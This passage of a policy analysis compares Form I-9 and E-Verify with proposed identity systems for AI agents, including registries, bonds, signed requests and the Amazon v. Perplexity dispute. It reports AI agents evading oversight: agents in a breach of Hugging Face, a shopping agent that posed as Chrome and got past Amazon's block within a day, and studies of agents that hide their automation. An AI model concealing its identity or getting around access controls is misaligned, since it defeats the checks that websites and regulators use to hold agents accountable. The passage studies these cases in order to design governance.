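Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the standards as voluntary for most organizations, though contractors bidding for new federal work would be pushed to meet them. Gottheimer's office instead says federal agencies and contractors must build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. If meeting the standards became a condition of bidding, a firm that ignored them could lose far more than a modest fine, and the government would find out when the firm applied, without sending an inspector.

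The sponsors are mostly worried about agents that employees or vendors have started on a firm's network without the firm's knowledge. An inventory would help with that, and a firm can hardly register agents it does not know about. But in their account the sponsors do not mention a public register or a duty to show the inventory to customers or counterparties, so an airline dealing with Larch's agent would learn nothing from the inventory.

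### Agent IDs without a mandate

Researchers have designed identification systems that could start without Congress. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu's workshop proposal of August 2026 would work roughly like this for Larch's agent:

1. Larch registers the agent through a third party.

2. The agent receives a pseudonymous identifier, a code that does not display Larch's name but allows someone to trace the agent to Larch if necessary.

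3. The identifier leads to a profile that describes the agent.

4. The airline chooses how much to check. Checks come in tiers, and all of them are optional. It might accept a $90 booking after confirming that the identifier exists, but read the full profile and ask who is behind the agent before accepting a $40,000 group booking.

Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, has developed related ideas with several groups of co-authors. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of a system, such as a single conversation with a chatbot, and attaching information about the system to it. Chan and his colleagues compare this to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about all 747s. They expect demand for IDs to come from firms and people who want to know what they are dealing with.

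*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three tools that a registry tends to combine. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law already recognizes. Certification supports claims about how the agent behaves. An agent ID identifies a particular instance of an agent and can include the other information. The AI AGENT Act would provide much of the identity binding and certification through its registry and certifiers. It would leave agent IDs to NIST, which would have 180 days to identify or write technical standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration.

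Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a tiered register with a bond, which is money or a guarantee put up in advance to cover later claims. If registration required a $50,000 bond, victims of the fraudster behind the defunct florist could claim on it even if nobody ever found him. But if 5,000 customers had each lost $100, they would recover only a tenth of their losses. A bigger bond would cover more of their losses but also shut out more honest small firms, so tiers make sense, with a lighter burden on an agent that only compares prices than on one that holds deposits.

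### How the designs compare with Form I-9

The table sets out how each proposal handles the problems that undid the 1986 paper check.

| Design | Does the credential identify the particular agent? | Who must check? | What if nobody checks? | Standard of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form I-9 | Poorly, since forged and borrowed papers passed | The employer, for every hire | Fines, if inspectors come | Knowledge for hiring, close to strict for paperwork |
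| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | No, it identifies the provider | Nobody, though platforms may refuse unregistered agents | No clear penalty for the platform | Reasonable measures, or a pattern of violations |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Depends on NIST's standards | Federal agencies and contractors | Contractors might lose federal work | None in the sponsors' account |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Only if the agent can prove the identifier is its own | Nobody | Nothing | Ordinary law |
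| Chan and colleagues | Yes, with an ID for each instance | Nobody, unless a counterparty insists | Nothing | Ordinary law |
| Werbach | Only if the agent can prove the entry is its own | Nobody | Victims can still claim on the bond | Ordinary law, with protections for those who register |
| Arbel and colleagues | Yes, while the private key stays secret | Whoever deals with the agent | Joint liability | Skipping the check is enough |

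Only Arbel and colleagues would penalize a counterparty for failing to check who is behind an agent. The voluntary designs rely on counterparties to check out of self-interest, which will work in some markets. A lender that gives money to a fake agent loses the money, so it already has a strong reason to check, and a legal duty would add little. A ticket seller, however, gets the same price from a fan as from a reseller's agent that has bought 400 seats under false names. Fans are harmed, and the seller may prefer not to know who is buying. Employers of unauthorized workers were in the same position. Voluntary checks are therefore likely to be weakest where the harm falls on outsiders, which is where Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability was worth imposing.

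Large platforms may err in the opposite direction, by excluding agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects agents acting only for their users to ignore ordinary advertising and impulse offers, which would hurt platforms that depend on both. A platform with its own shopping agent also has a motive to keep rivals out. The AI AGENT Act therefore subjects refusals to close scrutiny, much as the 1986 law's ban on discrimination did with employers who asked for too many documents. That design is reasonable for large platforms that want to exclude agents. Smaller shops that want every sale would need pressure to check agents, but the bill does not apply to them.

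If shops have a good way to check agents, the fault standard matters less for them, because their logs would record whether they ran the check. Under the AI AGENT Act, the hard question is then whether the provider took "reasonable measures," because that is a matter of judgment and a certificate lets the provider start with the presumption in its favor.

### Copies and forks

A photograph can link an identity card to one human worker, but an AI agent can run as 200 copies at once, all with the same instructions and credential. Larch might have good reason to do this on a day when a snowstorm cancels 3,000 flights. Registration under the AI AGENT Act would not distinguish one copy from another. The draft restricts handing authority to another company's agent, but not to more copies of the provider's own agent.

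Copying weakens even a cryptographic check. When an airline verifies a signature, it learns only that the sender holds Larch's private key, so if an employee copies the agent and its key onto a laptop at home, both versions pass. Larch can reduce the danger by keeping the key on a secure server and requiring each copy to request a pass that expires after a few minutes. A stolen copy would then soon stop working unless the thief could reach the server, whereas few employers could recall a borrowed Social Security card so quickly.

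Copies of an agent can also together exceed limits on its authority unless someone keeps a total. Suppose the registry in Arbel and colleagues' design capped Larch's agent at $5,000 a day. If each airline compared only its own sale with the cap, 200 copies could together spend $1 million and pass every check. A running total would solve this, as it does for a credit card, but the registry would need a report of every purchase.

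Forks pose a different problem. A fork is a copy that someone then changes, for example by rewriting its instructions, giving it access to a bank account, or replacing the underlying model. It may then behave quite differently from the original that the certifier examined. To detect such changes, a registry could record a digital fingerprint of the agent's files, which changes whenever a file does. But developers edit agents constantly, so requiring a new registration for every edit would be unworkable. An agent that remembers past conversations can also change its behavior without any edit.

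A practical system would probably register the firm once and require a new assessment only after significant changes, such as a new power to spend money. Someone would have to define those changes in advance. The June draft requires "periodic" assessments but doesn't specify how often or which changes would trigger one.

For many purposes an exact count is unnecessary. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and more than 1,200 shared a message board, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's account of an investigation by the evaluator METR. Anyone seeking compensation needed to know only that the agents were OpenAI's. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI reported on July 21 that its agents were responsible. An ID could have revealed this sooner only if the agents had presented it, and agents breaking into a system have no reason to present one.

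An exact count matters more when the firm behind the agents disappears or no person controls them. Arbel and colleagues would give the legal identity to a company that AI agents run. For ordinary deployers, registering the firm should mostly be enough. It also has an advantage over any human identity system, because deregistering Larch would disable every copy at once at any counterparty that checks. The owners could still register again under another company name, which is another reason to require a bond with each registration.

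### Privacy

If an agent showed the same number at every website, those sites or the registry could assemble a record of everything it does for its user, which could include medical purchases, political donations and bank transfers. This privacy objection is stronger than the one that kept a national identity card out of the 1986 Act, because an identity card doesn't record where its holder shops.

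Hadfield and colleagues' pseudonymous identifier is one way to address privacy concerns. It would work like a license plate, which other drivers can note but cannot trace to a name without an official's help. Firms also have a weaker claim to secrecy than people do, since they already register their names and addresses with governments, often publicly. If the identifier points to Larch, which serves thousands of customers, it reveals little about any one of them.

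The reply is less convincing for people who run their own agents. A pseudonym used on every website still allows tracking, and one purchase delivered to a home address could reveal the agent's owner. A different pseudonym for each website would prevent the sites from linking their records, and *Personhood credentials* proposes the same technique for proving that someone is human. But five shops defrauded by one agent would see five unrelated pseudonyms, and only the registrar could connect them. The registrar would need rules about when it may do so, such as after a court order or a certain number of complaints. The AI AGENT Act draft would require hobbyists to register, but it has no such rules and does not specify whether the public could search the register for their names.

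## E-Verify and workers using other people's identities

E-Verify compares the details on a new worker's Form I-9 with government records. A counterfeit card with an invented Social Security number could pass the 1986 paper check, but it usually fails E-Verify because the number has no matching record. E-Verify cannot reliably detect a worker who uses someone else's genuine number, because that number does have a record.

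### From Form I-9 to a final nonconfirmation

Congress authorized the system in 1996 as one of three pilot programs. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), an agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), now runs it. An employer that enrolls signs an agreement, passes an online test and must then check every new hire, citizens included. The research firm Westat described the procedure in an evaluation for DHS, *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), and USCIS has since added checks of passports and driver's licenses. A check now runs like this:

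1. The worker completes Form I-9 and shows documents. Within three working days of the hire, the employer types in the worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number, claimed citizenship status and certain document numbers.

2. E-Verify compares the name, date of birth and number with Social Security records. If the worker claims to be a citizen and the records agree, the system tells the employer that the worker is authorized.

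3. If the worker claims to be a noncitizen with permission to work, E-Verify also checks immigration records.

4. For a passport, a permanent resident's card or a work permit, the system displays the photograph on file, and the employer compares it with the photograph on the document.

5. For a driver's license, the system looks up the number in state records, but it has no access to the states' license photographs.

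6. If something does not match, the employer rechecks its typing. In immigration cases a USCIS employee may then search further records, usually within a day.

7. If the mismatch remains, E-Verify issues a tentative nonconfirmation. The employer must inform the worker, who has eight federal working days to contact the Social Security Administration or USCIS. In the meantime the employer may not dismiss the worker, delay training or cut pay.

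8. If the worker does not contest the finding, or cannot correct the record, E-Verify issues a final nonconfirmation. The employer must then dismiss the worker or notify USCIS that it is keeping him or her.

Suppose that Saguaro Linen, the invented Phoenix laundry, now uses E-Verify, and someone applies for a job under the identity of Elena Ruiz, a citizen who lives in Ohio. The applicant says she is a citizen and presents a forged Social Security card, which carries no photograph, and a forged license with Ruiz's name and license number but the applicant's own picture. Ruiz's name, birth date and Social Security number match the Social Security records, and the license number exists. The manager sees that the license photograph matches the applicant. The checks all succeed without showing that the applicant is Ruiz.

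The photograph check in step 4 would have helped only if she had shown one of the documents it covers. Even then, a real green card borrowed from a cousin who looks like her would probably pass, since the card and the government's file would both show the cousin. In May and June 2008 the photograph check was available for only 4% of workers, and Westat estimated that it raised the share of unauthorized workers that E-Verify caught from 45.8% to 46.0%.

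### How many unauthorized workers passed

Nobody can observe how many unauthorized workers E-Verify clears, because they look the same as authorized workers. Westat therefore combined the figures it could count with an estimate of the rest, using about 1.7 million checks from April to June 2008.

Westat first estimated how many unauthorized workers the system had stopped. Per 10,000 checks, about 360 led to a tentative nonconfirmation, and about 50 of those workers later proved that they were authorized. From interviews and file reviews, Westat judged that employers had told only 60 to 80% of wrongly flagged workers about the problem, and that a few of those told had chosen not to contest it. It therefore estimated that about 75 of the 360 were authorized and the other 285 were not.

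Westat then estimated how many of the workers checked were unauthorized. It started from the Pew Hispanic Center's estimate that 5.4% of the labor force was unauthorized. Adjusting for the states and industries where employers used E-Verify raised this to 6.7%. Unauthorized workers also change jobs more often, so they make up a larger share of new hires than of the workforce, which brought the figure to 10.7%. But between a quarter and a half of them work off the books, for employers unlikely to use E-Verify, which reduced the figure to between 5.4% and 8.0%. Westat settled on 6.2%, or 620 of every 10,000 checks, with a plausible range of 4.7% to 7.5%.

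| Per 10,000 checks | Cleared at first | Flagged at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized workers | 9,305 | 75 | 9,380 |
| Unauthorized workers | 335 | 285 | 620 |
| Total | 9,640 | 360 | 10,000 |

E-Verify thus cleared 335 of 620 unauthorized workers, or about 54%. The count of 285 it flagged is fairly solid, but the total of 620 is much less certain. If only 470 of the workers were unauthorized, E-Verify cleared 185 of them, or 39%. If 750 were, it cleared 465, or 62%. Westat's own range, which also allows for doubt about the flagged workers, was 37% to 64%.

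The same evaluation put E-Verify's overall accuracy at about 96%. That is only about two percentage points more accurate than a system that cleared everyone, because 93.8% of workers were authorized.

Unauthorized workers whom E-Verify caught did not always lose their jobs, either. About 8% of the employers Westat surveyed admitted that they had never dismissed anyone after a final nonconfirmation or a finding that the worker was unauthorized. Workers who were dismissed could apply elsewhere, since employers ran no more than 12% of the country's new hires through E-Verify at the time.

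No newer official estimate seems to have replaced the 54%. Flatwater Free Press' *Unintended consequence* still relied on the 2009 evaluation when reporting on a raid in 2025. Figures for fiscal year 2019, when USCIS cleared nearly 98% of more than 39 million cases, allow a crude update. If 6.2% of those workers were still unauthorized, E-Verify would have stopped only about a third of them. That share may well have fallen, though, because unauthorized workers have had years to learn which employers use E-Verify and avoid them.

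### Authorized workers flagged by mistake

Checks that catch more borrowed identities also tend to wrongly flag more authorized workers, and USCIS has repeatedly had to choose between the two. In May 2008 it began checking naturalization records automatically when Social Security records failed to show that someone was a citizen. The share of foreign-born citizens wrongly flagged fell from 7.0% to 3.2%. But the new step had cleared 6,100 workers by the end of June, and Westat estimated that about 1,400 of them were unauthorized and using the details of naturalized citizens. Without the change, E-Verify would have caught about 48% of unauthorized workers instead of 46%.

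DHS then commissioned a second study of the flagged cases, Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012), which used 8.2 million checks from fiscal year 2009. Of the workers the system eventually cleared, 0.3% had first received a tentative nonconfirmation. The rate was 0.2% for citizens, 0.7% for permanent residents and 4.2% for other noncitizens with permission to work, whose status changes more often and whose records are spread across several agencies. Westat also estimated that 6% of final nonconfirmations went to people who were entitled to work.

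USCIS does not regard the 0.3% as errors. According to a summary on the E-Verify website, the system accurately flagged a mismatch in the data. That is a reasonable description of the software, but flagged workers can still be harmed. In the earlier evaluation, 59 of the 161 flagged workers who discussed the matter reported that their employers had penalized them while they contested the finding, for example by delaying their training or not paying them for work they had done.

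### Checks that never ran

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021) reports that in fiscal year 2019 USCIS cleared about 613,000 people without confirming that their driver's licenses existed and were valid. Some queries to the state records timed out, and others returned an error code or nothing at all. USCIS did not notice for at least a year that E-Verify was clearing workers despite these failures.

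For these 613,000 workers, about 1.6% of that year's checks, E-Verify did not even confirm that the license was real. The figure includes citizens, and most of the people in it probably had valid licenses and were entitled to work.

The system also cleared about 280,000 noncitizens, 9% of those it processed, without showing their employers a photograph. If an employer mistyped the number of a permanent resident's card, for instance, E-Verify could not find the card and skipped the photo comparison, when it should have passed the case to a USCIS examiner. When E-Verify could not find an immigration document, it scored the match between the worker's details and government records from 0 to 99%, and it was supposed to clear only workers who scored at least 50%. Over about six months it cleared almost 3,000 people below that threshold, more than 2,700 of them with a score of zero.

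USCIS first planned to set the threshold at 70%, but managers chose 50% to reduce the number of cases that needed human review. Their concern about delay was reasonable, because employers dislike slow answers and most can stop using E-Verify. USCIS accepted all ten of the auditors' recommendations, including a study of the right threshold and talks with the states about license photographs. Officials had not asked for the photographs before because they expected the states to refuse.

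### Who uses it

E-Verify is voluntary for most employers but mandatory for federal contractors and firms in states that require it. About 180,000 employers were using it in early 2010, according to FCW's *E-Verify fails to catch half of unauthorized workers, study reveals*. By June 2025 the number was nearly 1.4 million, which the Migration Policy Institute calculates as 14% of all US employers. The other 86% rely on Form I-9 alone. E-Verify covers a larger share of hires than of employers because big companies are more likely to enroll, and Walmart and Starbucks both have. The system stops during government shutdowns, most recently from October 1 to 9, 2025.

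Broader use of E-Verify would leave rejected workers fewer other employers to try, but it would also give them more reason to borrow a real identity. Amy Peck, an employment lawyer quoted by Flatwater Free Press, recalls that before E-Verify a worker might just make up a number. She thinks identity theft and borrowing rise as more employers use the system. This effect follows from how the check works, but nobody seems to have measured its size.

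### Two employers that relied on it

On June 10, 2025, federal agents raided Glenn Valley Foods, a meatpacking plant in Omaha, Nebraska. Its executives said they had used E-Verify when hiring workers, and the local congressman, Don Bacon, said the company had complied fully.

The government had found the workers by other means. According to *Take Back America Task Force Operation in South Omaha* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nebraska, investigators had audited the plant's I-9 forms and already had numerous complaints from people whose identities workers there were using. During the raid, they encountered about 76 people working under Social Security numbers issued to someone else.

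ICE (2025), the immigration enforcement agency that led the raid, reported about 70 workers and more than 100 victims. A nursing student in Missouri lost tuition assistance because records showed earnings that were not hers. The tax authorities asked a victim in Colorado to repay more than $5,000. ICE had an interest in stressing this harm because much of the public sympathized with the workers, but false earnings records do cause such problems.

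News From The States reports that prosecutors never charged the company, and that public documents showed only one worker convicted of a crime related to identity fraud. It is unclear whether the government imposed a civil fine. David Adams, a lawyer whom HR Dive interviewed soon after the raid, saw no sign in the press coverage that the company had broken the law. By July 22, about 17 of the workers had been deported, 25 were in detention and 25 were out on bail.

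The raid hurt the plant mainly through the loss of its staff. The Irish Times' *US ICE agents took half their workforce. What do they do now?* (2025) describes how Gary Rohwer, the owner, asked officials for a better system and was told to keep using E-Verify. An agent gave the company a hotline number for hiring questions, and its president hung up after 57 minutes on hold. Fortune (2025) reported that agents at the raid had described the system to executives as "broken" and "flawed".

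By contrast, a DHS spokesperson called it "reckless" for the police department of Old Orchard Beach, Maine, to rely on E-Verify. The department had hired an officer whom E-Verify cleared but who, according to DHS, lacked valid permission to work. The Migration Policy Institute mentions no other consequence for the department. It does not suggest that the officer had used someone else's identity, so the government's records may have been wrong or may not yet have shown a change in his status. At the time, DHS was urging employers to recheck their staff with E-Verify because the administration was ending programs that had let many immigrants work legally.

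If relying on E-Verify is reckless, an employer has to make further inquiries, but asking some workers for extra documents exposes the employer to a discrimination charge under the 1986 Act.

### A passed check as a defense

Under the 1996 law, a confirmation from E-Verify creates a presumption that the employer did not knowingly hire an unauthorized worker. The government can rebut this presumption only with evidence that the employer knew. But an employer that keeps a worker after a final nonconfirmation is presumed to have broken the law.

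E-Verify is a large improvement on the paper check with the 285 workers it stopped in Westat's example, because an employer that kept one of them would have left a record of the violation. But with the 335 it cleared, a dishonest employer is in a better position than before. In 1989 Saguaro Linen's dishonest manager had only a tidy form to show inspectors, while a manager who now tells applicants to find a citizen's details also has a government confirmation.

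Employers can also use the system to screen applicants. The rules forbid running a check before offering someone a job, but at least 27 of the 108 employers that Westat visited had done it. Of 42 that denied doing so as a general practice, 35 had at least one worker who remembered it happening. Many of these employers did not know the rule. But a dishonest employer could check every applicant and hire only those who passed, so it would never have a final nonconfirmation on file for anyone it employed.

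As with the paper check, prosecutors usually need someone to talk. *E-Verify flaws exposed in ICE raid at Phoenix sports grill* (Gonzalez and Ruelas, 2026) reports that a kitchen manager for Zipps Sports Grill in Phoenix admitted to overseeing the hiring of mostly undocumented workers with fraudulent documents at the chain's 14 local restaurants.

A raid can take away an employer's workers even if they passed the check. In the expected-penalty formula, Glenn Valley's lost workers belong to *L*, the costs of being caught other than the fine. But honest and dishonest employers lose workers in the same way, so the threat of a raid gives neither much reason to check more carefully, and it gives both a reason to avoid applicants who look or sound foreign.

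Removing the protection would have the same effect that strict liability would have had under the paper check. The protection makes sense, but the check is flawed.

Westat recommended that DHS test fingerprints or other biometric checks, which would close most of the gap. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute agrees that E-Verify would need biometric checks to work, but he is "radically opposed" to the national identity program he thinks they would require. A less intrusive recommendation was to search the records for Social Security numbers that appear too often or in suspicious patterns. This would produce some false alarms, because many people hold two jobs, but it might have linked the complaints about Glenn Valley's workers to the checks that had cleared them.

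### Borrowed registrations

A registry of AI agents could have the same weakness as E-Verify if shops and airlines only looked up the registration number an agent supplied. Larch Travel would send its number with every booking, so staff at any airline or hotel it dealt with could copy it. A fraudster's agent could then present the number, and the lookup would return Larch's valid entry. Larch would receive the complaints, much as the nursing student in Missouri bore the consequences of someone else's wages, and might lose its registration.

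The cryptographic signature that Arbel and colleagues propose would prevent this, because Larch could sign a booking without revealing its private key, whereas people have to disclose their Social Security numbers to use them.

A registered firm could still lend its credential by signing for strangers' agents for a fee, as a relative might lend a green card, and every check would pass. But the law could make the firm liable for everything signed with its key. This would be fair to a company that rents out its credential, though the same rule would be unfair to the owner of a stolen Social Security number, who is usually a victim. It would deter only lenders with something to lose, so Werbach's bond would help.

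The Old Orchard Beach case points to a separate risk, that a registry's records may be wrong or out of date. Agents are easier to police than workers in this respect, because a counterparty can check an agent's registration at every transaction, while most employers check a worker once. It would still be wrong to penalize a shop for trusting an entry that the regulator had failed to update.

A regulator could also test how well its check works before deciding how much protection to give firms that use it. Westat had to infer E-Verify's miss rate from labor statistics and interviews because nobody knew which workers were unauthorized. For AI agents, the regulator could instead build a few thousand test agents, some with valid registrations and others with borrowed or revoked ones, send them to shops that had agreed to take part, and count how many of the agents with borrowed or revoked registrations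 passed the check. If the check missed 1% of them, a shop that ran it would deserve strong protection, but if it missed half, the regulator should fix the check before letting any firm use it as a defense.

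## Amazon v. Perplexity and AI agents that pass as people

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a shopping agent that works inside customers' Amazon accounts. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet. When the Assistant shops, Amazon receives a valid login, and the activity looks like that of a person using an ordinary browser.

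As Judge Milan Smith explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the appeals court's opinion, Comet runs on the customer's computer, much as Google Chrome does. A purchase goes roughly like this:

1. A customer who has logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find, for example, a desk lamp.

2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.

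3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.

4. The browser on the customer's computer carries them out, and Amazon's servers respond to that browser.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The appeal turned on this.

### What Amazon alleged

A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a short text that names the software making the request. Some AI companies put their agent's name in it so that sites can recognize the agent, but Perplexity chose not to. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba accused it of presenting Comet as Google Chrome.

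By Amazon's account, the dispute began in November 2024, when an older Perplexity feature was placing orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. Perplexity agreed to stop. Amazon noticed the Assistant in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. According to PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the complaint, Amazon alleged that a Perplexity executive falsely denied that Comet was "agentic". Amazon says it put up a technical barrier on August 19 and that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got past it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

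Amazon complained that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, and that attackers could hijack Comet to steal customers' data. Perplexity replied that customers' passwords stay on their own devices and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Amazon's worry about security is reasonable, but even a secure agent would cost Amazon money if it ignored advertising, and Amazon has AI shopping tools of its own.

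### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and a similar California law. Perplexity answered that the customer was the one using Amazon's site. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout, and argued that its software has no intent apart from what the user directs it to do.

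The district court sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026, though it had earlier indicated that the question was close. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Her preliminary injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect.

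On August 4 three judges threw out the injunction. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the decision as the first from a federal appeals court on how the hacking law applies to AI agents. The judges reasoned that the act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is only a tool. They concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had used the tool to enter Amazon's servers, and that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not count as entry. They also followed the rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal statute narrowly. They warned that under Amazon's reading, shoppers who used Comet might be guilty of helping to commit a crime.

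This is a sensible reading of a law against hacking, but it is less convincing as an account of who controls the agent, because when a customer asks for a desk lamp, Perplexity's servers determine which pages the agent opens. The judges seem to have recognized this difficulty. They left open whether a company with more control over its agent might count as entering Amazon's servers, and whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other kinds of law, such as tort. They also pointed out that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

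On September 10 the appeals court denied Amazon a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21 Amazon amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and to rely on contract law, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). That left the case in the district court, with no injunction in force and no final ruling. Since the appeals judges limited their decision to the record before them, new facts about how Comet works could still change the result.

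Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords.

A contract claim has a practical weakness because the people who have plainly accepted Amazon's terms are its customers. Amazon suspended some customers' accounts over the Assistant, then reversed course, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP's article argues that the users who deploy the agent may be the more appropriate legal target, because a principal is responsible for an agent's conduct. That argument fits Larch Travel, which knows what its agent is for, better than it fits a shopper who probably doesn't know what a user-agent string is.

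A law on undeclared agents would therefore have to explicitly cover the company that supplies the agent. If it penalized whoever "accesses" a site with such an agent, the penalty would fall on the shopper under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act puts its duties on the provider, but it may not cover an agent that clicks through a site in the customer's own browser, as the Assistant does.

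### How a borrowed login resembles a borrowed identity

When someone else uses Elena Ruiz's real name, birth date and Social Security number to get a job, E-Verify finds a match. Similarly, when an agent uses a customer's account, the password is correct, the purchase history is real, the card works and the delivery address exists. These checks confirm the account but don't show who is operating it. More checks of this sort would not help much, because if Amazon sent a security code to the customer's phone, the customer could approve the login.

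Because the customer consents, the case is closer to a cousin lending a green card than to the case of Ruiz, who never agreed to anything. That consent may also make the conduct lawful, since people are generally free to have someone else do their shopping, whereas a cousin cannot transfer permission to work. Amazon objects mainly to the concealment, but the hacking law does not require an agent to identify itself, so a registration law would have to create that duty.

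Amazon was also much keener to keep the Assistant out than most employers are to keep out unauthorized workers. It had commercial reasons to do so, and it told the court that its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block the Assistant. Even so, it could not rely on its barrier for more than a day. Amazon knew whom to sue because Perplexity markets Comet under its own name.

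### How often agents declare themselves

Nobody can count undeclared agents directly, for the same reason that nobody can count the unauthorized workers whom E-Verify clears. Researchers have instead examined what agents' makers document. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 AI agents and found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could use to verify them. Six explicitly used an identifying string like Chrome's. Some agents may disclose themselves without documenting it, so the figure of 21 could overstate the problem. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) examined six popular web agents and found features for concealing automation in all the open-source ones.

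Agents have a reason to stay quiet, because websites often turn away those that declare themselves. In October 2026 Chen, Chen and Karray, in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), tested 4,705 popular websites. Their program requested each page under 15 different names, in between requests in which it gave the name of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only the name changed, and a refusal counted only if the site had served the page to Chrome. Sites refused as follows:

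| Name the program gave | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox, an ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User, Anthropic's page-fetching agent | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page-fetching agent | 21.2% |
| GPTBot, OpenAI's collector of training data | 26.2% |

The figures come from a university network. In a smaller sample from a home connection, 16% of sites refused ChatGPT-User, and only 8 to 11% of less popular sites refused agents of this type. Similarly, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a separate audit of roughly 555 online shops, found that about a fifth challenged or refused at least one of two visitors that declared themselves automated on September 30, 2026.

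Most of these refusals seem to be aimed at impostors. Chen and colleagues took 180 pages that had refused their program when it called itself Claude-User, and had Anthropic's real fetching service request them. The service retrieved 77% of the pages. Sites blocked it on only 2%, and it declined to fetch another 14%, for example because a site's published rules disallowed such agents. The real service sends its requests from network addresses that Anthropic publishes, so sites can verify its identity. An honest agent from a small company without such addresses faces the same refusals as an impostor.

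### What a signed request proves

Signed requests offer such a company another way to prove who it is. The main standard under development, Web Bot Auth, works in general terms like this:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes in an online directory.

2. The agent attaches to each request a signature made with the private key.

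3. The website gets the public key from the directory and checks the signature.

4. If the two match, the site knows that the request came from someone who holds the private key, and it can decide whether to let the agent in.

When the AI Agent Index appeared in February 2026, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of its 30 agents that signed its requests, though others may have followed since. It is unclear how many websites check signatures. In *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*, Cloudflare reported on a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains and called the web "not very" ready for agents. Cloudflare sells services that filter websites' traffic and has promoted signed requests. The standard for signing requests is unfinished. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the group writing it adopted a draft of the protocol in September 2026 and still needs a format for showing that a user has delegated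 a task to the agent.

A valid signature shows who holds the key, but not what software the key holder is running. If Perplexity signed the Assistant's requests and then replaced the underlying model, the signatures would look the same. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, so a signature does not even establish that a language model is involved. It also does not show that the agent meets any safety rule. A certifier could attach a certificate to the key, but the certificate would describe the agent as it was when it was assessed. Secure chips can attest which program a server is running, which would reveal the replacement. Knowing whether that program is safe would still depend on how well someone had tested it.

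### Is this stronger than a paper card?

A shop can check an agent's signature on every request without learning the secret key behind it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues for combining a signature that identifies the agent with a token that links it to its user's existing account. If Perplexity had used both, Amazon would have known that the Assistant was Perplexity's and which customer had sent it.

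Comet shows the limit of this reply. Signatures defeat an agent that falsely claims an identity requiring one, such as a fraudster's program posing as the Assistant. By Amazon's account, the Assistant claimed only to be a customer using Chrome, and ordinary customers do not sign their requests. A missing document stops the hiring process because everyone must show one, but a website admits most visitors without any document and so treats an agent that presents nothing as a person. Better cryptography does not change that unless sites also ask human shoppers for proof, which would bring back the privacy objections to a national identity card.

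The incentives also differ from those in Chen and colleagues' test, where sites mostly admitted an agent once they could tell it was genuine, so an honest agent would gain by signing. Amazon refused the Assistant after learning that it was Perplexity's, so a signature would have helped Amazon block it more reliably. A duty to declare is therefore likely to work much better alongside some right of access, such as the one that the AI AGENT Act would create on large platforms. Without such a right, agents that customers want but platforms don't would have the most to lose by identifying themselves.

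A penalty on providers would at least be easier to prove than a penalty on employers. Inspectors needed a witness to show that Saguaro Linen's manager knew about a forged card, but a regulator could check whether a commercial shopping agent declares itself by installing it, sending it to a test website and reading what the site receives. The regulator could repeat the test after each update, and the provider could hardly claim not to know how its own product behaves. For any agent on public sale, this would push the chance of finding and proving a violation in the expected-penalty formula close to 100%. Testing would do little about open-source agents that people modify and run on their own computers, where there may be no provider to fine and the regulator has no copy to test.

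## Walmart's cleaners and hiring through contractors

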